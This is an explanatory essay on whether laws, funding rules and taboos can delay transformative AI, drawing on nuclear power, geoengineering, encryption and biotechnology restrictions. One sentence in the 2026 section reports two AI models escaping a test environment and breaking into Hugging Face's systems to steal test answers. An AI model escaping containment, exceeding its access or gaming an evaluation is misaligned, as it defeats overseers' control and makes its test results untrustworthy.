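# Can legal and social restrictions change when transformative AI arrives?

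## What would it mean for law or custom to change the date of an AI transition?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its arrival date depends partly on engineering and partly on what people permit. A restriction is any law, treaty, funding rule, professional norm or taboo that forbids work on a technology or makes it harder, such as a licensing requirement or a funder's refusal to support certain kinds of research. Restrictions could delay transformative AI by weeks or by decades, have no effect on its date, or in some circumstances bring it forward.

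### Two dates

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) gave two definitions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One is based on effect and covers AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The other is more detailed and based mostly on ability. For instance, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. It would also qualify if it could do all the scientific work needed to develop another technology that then drove the transition. Karnofsky thought AI with such abilities would quite likely cause the transition, but noted that it would not necessarily do so.

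Both versions leave a lot to judgment. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

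For questions of timing, the gap between ability and effect matters more than the vagueness, because it means the transition has two dates. The capability date is when AI systems exist that could transform the economy, and the economic date is when they have done so. Between these dates, AI has to spread through firms, hospitals, schools and government offices, and this adoption has its own bottlenecks. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, expects these bottlenecks to persist even if AI comes to design its own successors. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark pointed out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen earlier than a constitution allows.

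A restriction can therefore change one date without changing the other. A law that lets only human doctors prescribe medicines doesn't affect the capability date but may delay the economic date by years. A limit on chips delays the capability date and usually the economic date too, though not always by the same amount. If hospitals need ten years to reorganise around AI and can start with existing models, a one-year delay to the next model may delay their reorganisation by much less than a year.

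### What the transition needs

An enabling technology is anything the transition needs as an input. Developers train and run AI models on chips, and better or cheaper chips let them build a larger model for the same money. Data centres bring together enough chips for a single large training run. Electric power limits how many chips can operate at once, and new power stations and grid connections raise that limit. Together, these inputs supply compute, the computing power developers use to train, study and run models. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Models learn from data, and the right new data can make possible a skill that extra compute alone would not. Researchers find the algorithms and choose the experiments, so having more researchers, or better ones, speeds up the search.

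The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed biology as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, alongside intelligent computers, large networks, and close links between people and machines. Embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among embryos by their genomes, might increase the number of exceptional researchers a generation later. Editing an embryo's genome could go further, because it would not limit parents to the variation among their existing embryos. Brain emulation, copying a brain's structure into software closely enough that the copy works like the original, would produce a machine with human abilities before anyone understood how to design one.

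Restricting an input changes the date of an AI transition only if that input is scarce, or if the restriction makes it scarce. A cap on new data centres, for example, changes little in a country whose power companies cannot supply the ones already planned. Anthropic named chip manufacture, the expansion of the electricity grid and the bandwidth of connections between machines as possible limits on further progress. The company has also met a limit in its own work. Once Claude was writing most of its code, the speed at which people could review that code became the bottleneck. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

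### Kinds of restriction

A ban forbids a line of work, and a moratorium halts it temporarily, either by law or by agreement among the people who do it. A licence allows the work on conditions, such as a safety test or an inspection. Export controls leave a technology legal at home and limit who abroad may have it, but they can reach further. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service altogether for several weeks so that the company could comply with such controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Funding rules do not forbid work, but withdrawing money from a field that depends on public grants can have nearly the same effect as a ban.

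Norms and taboos can restrict research without a law. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described how the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to withhold details of nuclear research so that it would not help Germany. She also cited research on human intelligence, which is legal but slowed by stigma.

Grace counted as slowing AI anything that lowers the general speed of progress (such as a fall in funding), anything that moves people and money from dangerous work to other work, and any halt to a category of systems until someone can show that they are safe. Rules can have these effects even if they were written for other purposes. When Grace ran a survey, she roughly estimated that complying with European data protection law and research ethics review took perhaps more than half of the effort.

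### A delay is different from a slower rate

A restriction changes the date of an AI transition if the transition would have happened at a different time without it. Nobody observes what would have happened without the restriction, so the possibilities are easier to see in an invented case where both dates are known.

Suppose AI models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one working day, and the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months. They would reach a milestone of 32 working days after five doublings, or 35 months. If a government stops all AI development for six months and progress then resumes at its old speed, the milestone arrives in 41 months. If the government instead imposes a rule that halves the rate of progress, each doubling takes 14 months and the milestone arrives in 70 months.

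The stop delays every later milestone by the same six months. The rule that halves the rate of progress causes a longer delay the further away a milestone is, as a second milestone at ten doublings shows.

| Months until arrival | Milestone at 5 doublings | Milestone at 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 35 | 70 |
| Six-month stop, then the old rate | 41 | 76 |
| Rate halved throughout | 70 | 140 |
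| Six-month stop, then full catch-up | 35 | 70 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who favours a stop. If researchers keep thinking and chip makers keep making chips during the six months, developers may restart with more to work with than they had before. This unused capacity is called an overhang. To reach the first milestone on the original date, developers must fit five doublings into the remaining 29 months, or one every 5.8 months, which is not an extreme acceleration. If they recover only three of the six lost months, they reach it in month 38. A large enough overhang could in principle bring a milestone forward to before its original date.

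The seven-month figure is real, but it describes past progress, and recent progress has been faster. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes humans if the model can complete it with 50% reliability. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. On METR's revised set of tasks, the doubling time is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These numbers depend on the choice of tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest ones, so the exact pace is uncertain. Still, the faster the pace, the more progress a stop of a given length forgoes. A six-month stop forgoes a little less than one doubling at the older pace and about two at the pace since 2024.

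### From Vinge to the pause letter

People have argued for more than thirty years about whether restraint could work, mostly without quantifying its effect. Vinge, who said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, thought laws and customs against it were useless. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument is about who gets there first, and it doesn't settle whether restraint would change the date. If the leader stops and a rival two years behind continues, the rival gets there first, but later than the leader would have.

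In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", the abandonment of research on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared much of Joy's fear but rejected his remedy. He argued that giving up whole fields would be economic suicide for a country and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He saw his disagreement with Joy as one about how narrow the restrictions should be.

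Two decades later, Grace found that people worried about AI still tended to dismiss the idea. She suspected that they treated any force above zero as unlimited, and so counted a temporary delay as no delay at all. She replied that such matters usually depend on finite quantities. Vinge's yes-or-no question then becomes one of how much delay, in months or years, and the answer could be "some, but not much."

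The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics as precedents for such a pause. It proposed a one-off delay only at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time and the companies that build them, so that developers could write shared safety rules.

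### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In a passage from the 1960s that Vinge quoted, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

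By 2026 AI companies had measurements of how much AI contributed to their own research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. As a standard test, the company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Choosing what to work on remained harder for the models. Anthropic's best model proposed a better next step in 64% of 129 cases where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

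In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that an AI fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. But Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who saw companies jumping on a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expected progress merely to continue, perhaps faster and perhaps not. Developments over the following months went against the more relaxed view. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was trying to build an automated AI researcher. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

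If that continues, each month of delay would postpone more progress than the last, while legislatures and treaty negotiators would work no faster than before. Once AI does the research, human researchers would no longer limit the pace, which Anthropic expects to depend on compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. That would make controls on chips and data centres more effective, and rules or norms that act on human scientists less so.

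On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". About a week earlier, the public had learned that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a set capability level come into being in a given jurisdiction. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and pacing in this sense slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

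The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. That was about 4% of the three companies' combined workforce. A much higher proportion of senior scientists signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, complained that the wording understated the danger. The wording probably had to be vague for so many people to sign.

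The signatories agreed with Vinge that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, but they did not accept that it must prevent them all from slowing down together.

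## Can societies hold back a technology that pays?

Vinge's view that competition defeats restraint is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and people can do little but adapt. Determinists cite the long run of history, rivalry between states, and inventors who make the same discovery independently. These arguments bear much more on whether a technology arrives than on when.

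### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological work as a whole never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If a government banned a single field, this condition would still hold because the rest of science would carry on. Bostrom expected better instruments and knowledge either to open another route to the same capability or to make the neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort would finish it.

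Bostrom accepted that the conjecture might be false. Some capabilities could be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop the only technology that could provide one of them. A permanent worldwide ban on that technology would have the second result. He also accepted that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner than others. The conjecture includes no date, so it is consistent with a delay of fifty years or five hundred.

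In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, argued that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. He was responding to critics of technological determinism, who say that a technology only makes new choices possible. In his account, groups can ignore a technology until one of them gains an advantage from it, after which the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. This argument concerns only the adoption of technologies that give an edge over rivals. Dafoe has also argued that whether determinism holds depends largely on the scale at which one looks.

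Competition affects timing. Countries adopt new technology faster when rivalry between states is stronger, according to Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, because leaders who fear attack or coercion pass policies that speed adoption. But the pressure can take a long time to work. Haym and Motin's *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025) sought an explanation in elite beliefs for why Meiji Japan modernised its state while Qing China failed to. Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95, much as Dafoe's mechanism would predict, but this was more than fifty years after Britain defeated China in the First Opium War.

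Determinists cite simultaneous discovery as evidence that inventions don't depend on particular inventors. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. The writer Brian Potter, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, noted that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had documented 150 such cases by 1922 and that Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into one of 1,546 cases, which Kelly (2010) took as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly added that ancient technologies appeared in a similar order on separate continents, and that trends such as the steady improvement in computer chips have held despite attempts to change them.

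Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that these lists show several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because their compilers never surveyed all ideas. Independent discovery also protects a technology only against the loss of one inventor. If Edison had died young, Swan would still have had a light bulb, but a law that bound both men could have held the technology back.

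Inventions often arrive late even when nobody is holding them back. Potter observed that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but Grace found that nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Clancy hypothesises, according to Progress Forum's summary, that a different history would have changed the timing, order and details of technologies but still produced similar kinds.

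### Choosing the order

Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible. But he was describing a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Frontier AI does not fit that description as long as it depends on chips that only a few enormous plants can make.

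Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Vaccines and sensors, for example, should come before new biological weapons. Even an imperfectly enforced restriction can help, because a two-year delay is enough if the defence is ready by then. The same principle can also justify haste. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could help people survive nanotechnology.

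To choose a good order, people have to know which technologies are dangerous. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes why they often find out too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. Late control is still possible, and governments restrained nuclear power, for example, after industry had started to build it.

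### Nuclear power

Grace responded to determinism by arguing that societies slow valuable technologies all the time. Her examples included fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs, nuclear energy and geoengineering. She also noticed that countries with quite different cultures had often adopted similar limits without any formal agreement. She guessed how valuable these technologies were and how much caution had slowed them. AI Impacts, the research group where she works, then investigated a few cases more closely.

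Commercial reactors were running by the late 1950s, so later restrictions could change only how widely countries adopted them. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Regulators kept adding safety requirements, and changes made during construction were especially damaging. American companies have completed only two reactors that they started after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began in 2013.

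Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the study, was unsure why the rules had tightened. Opponents of nuclear power may have deliberately used safety rules to stop it, or regulators may have had poor incentives. Rick Korzekwa noted in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for blocking something good. He saw the same imbalance in the ethics boards that review medical research. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month earlier, yet nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval.

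The decline has other possible explanations besides rules. Growth in American demand for electricity fell by more than half after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates made slow projects more expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after the decline had begun, so it cannot have been the original cause. Lost experience probably made the decline worse. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity had cut construction costs by a roughly constant fraction, so every cancelled plant removed a chance to learn to build the next one more cheaply. Costs rose in most countries, but South Korea's are about a quarter of America's, which suggests that reactors need not be as expensive as American ones.

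AI Impacts estimated that under better rules, nuclear electricity in the United States could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Moving a fifth of the country's generation from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what it spends on electricity. Replacing natural gas instead would save close to nothing. The health benefits are much larger, with roughly 20,000 fewer early deaths a year if nuclear replaced coal and 2,000 fewer if it replaced gas. But a power company cannot charge anyone for cleaner air. Korzekwa considered this uncertainty about who would capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show societies strongly resisting a tempting technology.

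Germany is a clearer example, because it closed plants it had already paid for. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, whom AI Impacts cited, estimated that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, did $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to return to nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the plan. France, by contrast, chose nuclear power after the oil shock without a parliamentary debate, and came to generate about 70% of its electricity from it.

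### Geoengineering

Opponents of solar geoengineering intervened much earlier in the technology's development. The best-known method would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts studied this case and estimated a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might see a net gain of around $10 billion a year, while most of the worldwide benefit would go to people elsewhere.

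AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the first proposal for solar geoengineering to 1974. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo for the next three decades, and in the early 2000s they still published only one or two papers a year on it. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Outdoor experiments have met more resistance. In 2011 a British research council postponed a test that would have used a balloon and a one-kilometre hose to spray a little water, and the researchers later cancelled it. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, objected. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reported that a city council also shut down an experiment with a machine that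 makes sea-salt mist.

*Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* groups the objections of governments, campaigners and academics under eight headings. Some concern physical risks or the worry that countries would put off cutting emissions. Others concern power and principle, such as the fear that nobody could govern the technology and the belief that using it would violate the Earth's integrity.

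AI Impacts judged the risks much smaller than those of continued warming. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) were far less confident. In the few models that researchers have tried, ten years of the same injection cools the planet by anywhere from less than 1°C to as much as 3°C. These scientists also doubt that small experiments could answer the important questions. With evidence this poor, a cautious government might hold back even without a taboo, although the taboo is partly why the evidence is poor. A government also loses little by waiting, since the particles would act within months or years and it could begin once warming did more harm.

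So the opposition probably delayed research by decades, but it may not have delayed deployment. The opposition has started to weaken. Since 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, has released sulphur dioxide from small balloons, and in 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology.

### Encryption

The United States had much less success with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could easily get permission to export weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys (about a trillion possible combinations), but not strong ones. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to still be able to read foreign messages.

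But researchers had published the main methods in the 1970s, and anyone with a computer could use them. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program, Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned it into their computers. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

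Even so, the controls led Netscape and other companies to sell weakened versions of their software abroad for years, so many ordinary foreign users got strong encryption later than Americans did. The controls mostly delayed people whom the government had little reason to fear, since anyone determined to hide a message could download Zimmermann's program.

### What a list of restrained technologies can prove

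Grace and AI Impacts started from technologies that people seemed to have resisted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes the method as brainstorming, asking others and searching existing writing, then choosing promising examples. Cases found this way can refute the claim that restraint never works, but they cannot show how often it works, because the search leaves out technologies that governments tried and failed to stop. Some candidates may also have failed for reasons other than restraint, such as airships, which AI Impacts lists but has not investigated and which may simply have been worse than aeroplanes.

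Lists of simultaneous discoveries have the same flaw in reverse, because they include only discoveries that were made. To estimate how often restraint succeeds, a researcher would have to list the technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous at some past date, regardless of what happened next, and then count how many came late or never.

Some biases make restraint look rarer than it was. A weapon nobody built leaves little evidence for historians. Maas notes in *No True Scotland* that arguments from competition are prone to survivorship bias. Determinists can also protect their theory from any evidence by deciding that societies which took another path were not truly technological. The choice of analogy matters too. Hatz (2025) mentions nuclear power, the internet and aviation as common analogies for AI, and someone who reasons from nuclear power will be more hopeful about restraint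 than someone who reasons from the internet.

### How AI compares

Nuclear power, geoengineering and encryption differ in several ways that could explain why restraint held in two of the cases and failed in the third. Three cases are too few to show which differences mattered most.

| Condition that helps restraint | Nuclear power | Geoengineering | Encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
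| Few possible producers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| Activity is easy to see | Yes | Yes, outdoors | No | Partly |
| Little military advantage from going ahead | Yes, for power plants | Probably | No | No |
| Producers capture little of the benefit | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Restraint began while the field was small | No | Yes | No | No |

AI most resembles nuclear power in its need for expensive equipment. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so a government has few companies to regulate. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the need for chips. A finished model is also a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can send it abroad as easily as Zimmermann's program.

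Data centres are as hard to hide as power stations, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. An inspector can recognise a reactor early in its construction, but Korzekwa pointed out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. A rule on training would therefore need some way to check what the chips are doing.

The incentives are much less favourable to restraint in AI. AI companies charge their users directly, and armies and intelligence agencies also want the technology, so Dafoe's mechanism should be strongest here. One reader of Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that a developer can train and release a model within a year and probably recover the cost a few years later, much sooner than a reactor builder could. That gives politicians a more immediate reason to oppose strict rules. A taboo among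 researchers, like the one that held back geoengineering, would also be harder to establish because so many people have already built careers in AI.

Beliefs about danger could change these incentives. Grace argued that if AI would probably destroy its makers, it is worth nothing to them, and understanding this would be enough to make them lose interest in building it. However, few developers think the danger is that great.

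Restrictions on AI may also have to meet a stricter standard to succeed. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so building fewer reduces the problem. Korzekwa warned that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as effective as nuclear regulation would still not be enough. American rules did not stop France from building reactors, and if one capable country kept developing AI while the others stopped, its progress would determine the capability date.

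## How long did restrictions delay biotechnology?

Biotechnology offers better evidence than nuclear power or geoengineering about how long restrictions delay a technology. Several restrictions on biotechnology began on a known date and applied to some scientists but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Even so, a fall in one country's output may mean that the work happened later or that it happened at about the same time somewhere else, and only a delay changes when the world gets the technology.

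### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a group around Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on such experiments until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and scientists observed it universally. However, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme would have been unlikely to disclose any experiments that broke it.

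The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with containment rules that still prohibited some experiments and allowed others only with special precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in mid-1976. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered both Harvard and MIT, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. The council instead halted the riskier work in the city for several months.

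The best-known estimate comes from the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines. In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, Walters judged that Asilomar and the committee had probably set research back by two or three years at most. He thought the main fault was that the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that NIH was loosening them too slowly. Fredrickson noticed that the rules also prevented many of the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were. NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 little oversight remained except by local committees.

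Walters was giving an opinion about a system he had helped to run. The delay would be hard to measure, because scientists everywhere had joined the halt and left no unrestricted country for comparison. The dates of the first products give a rough check. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976. Its scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in October 1982, nine years after the first experiments with the method.

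The guidelines required the strictest containment for work with human genes, so in 1978 a Harvard team in the race for insulin had to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Genentech's team built its gene from chemicals, which meant it faced much looser rules, and won the race. Most of the next four years went into scaling up production, testing the drug on patients and getting approval, all of which would have been necessary without the guidelines. The guidelines therefore probably delayed insulin by much less than Walters's upper limit.

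### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using a method that destroyed the embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could fund research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not the creation or study of new ones. Private and state funding remained legal. The federal funding limits lasted until March 2009.

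In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separately for American and foreign scientists. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998, but Bush's policy did not apply to it. They needed this comparison because American science was losing ground to the rest of the world in many fields. If the American share of stem cell work fell further than the American share of work on RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

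American output did fall further, to 51% below the expected level in 2001, when scientists were still waiting for Bush's decision, and 59% below it in 2002–03. The gap averaged 29% in 2004–07 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by 2007. If American scientists would otherwise have produced the same amount every year, these losses would add up to nearly three years of work over the seven years. But the field was growing, so the largest percentage losses came when expected output was smallest.

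The policy affected American scientists at leading universities less than those elsewhere. Output fell by about a third on average at the 25 leading universities, which recovered almost completely after 2003, and by 46% at other institutions. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists with less money had a harder time, because any laboratory that also held federal grants had to keep its unapproved stem cell work physically separate. Even Fred Gage of the well-known Salk Institute told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was limiting his effort in the field. Americans could also get around the limits by working with foreign scientists, and the number of papers they wrote together fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

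A later study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found that Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American work.

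Both studies found an early dip and a recovery, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's paper, so even a severe early fall hardly shows in a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research shifted towards states that funded it themselves. States provided $250 million in 2007, and California alone accounted for 30% of American papers. State money probably sustained the recovery but did not start it, since Furman and colleagues noted that little of it had arrived by 2004.

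Countries with stricter rules lost much more. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, as constrained by law or strong cultural norms. Together they accounted for 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25% to 28% in the comparison fields. Permissive countries such as Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea accounted for 54%, compared with roughly 40% in those fields. Some of them saw American hesitation as an opportunity. In interviews for a doctoral thesis that Vakili and colleagues cite, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that political struggles elsewhere gave them a real chance to matter in the field.

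These figures are good evidence that research moved, but they do not rule out that it was also delayed. Shares always add up to 100%, so when one group's share falls, another's must rise, even if the world does less research overall. Furman and colleagues compared worldwide follow-up work in the two fields and found no statistically significant difference, but one field had only 16 early papers, so they could have missed a moderate fall.

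Restrictions before 2001 may have mattered too. Biologists isolated embryonic stem cells from mice in 1981 but took another 17 years to isolate human ones. For most of that time the US government refused to fund research on human embryos, and Thomson relied on money from the company Geron. Technical difficulty, or a lack of interest in primates, explains at least part of the wait, because the funding ban did not cover monkey embryos and Thomson's laboratory still isolated monkey cells only about two years before human ones.

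The limits mattered less by the time they ended. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells with nearly the same abilities as embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using embryos. Bostrom's completion conjecture predicts this kind of alternative route, and this one came from one of the countries that had restricted the research.

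### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an emptied egg. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and dozens of countries later outlawed cloning a child. Some, including Germany and Italy, did not allow scientists to use the method on human cells even for stem cell research, according to Furman and colleagues. Scientists in Oregon nevertheless made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is still no credible report of a cloned child.

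Human reproductive cloning may be the most completely restrained biotechnology, but nobody can say how much of that restraint is due to laws and taboo. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. Doctors would have had good reason to refuse to clone a person even if it were legal. Demand is also weak, since few people want a child who is a genetic copy of someone else.

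Heritable gene editing has similar problems but more demand. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child has the change in every cell and can pass it on. The editing tool CRISPR made this practical from about 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, summarised in Foong (2025), *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, China changed its law afterwards, and He, now free, has gone back to gene editing research without government support. A Chinese guideline prohibits editing embryos for reproduction, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical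 research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*.

Many countries besides China forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 survey, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. Many of the prohibitions are older than CRISPR. Biopolitical Times' *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* cites the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty among 29 European countries. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial application.

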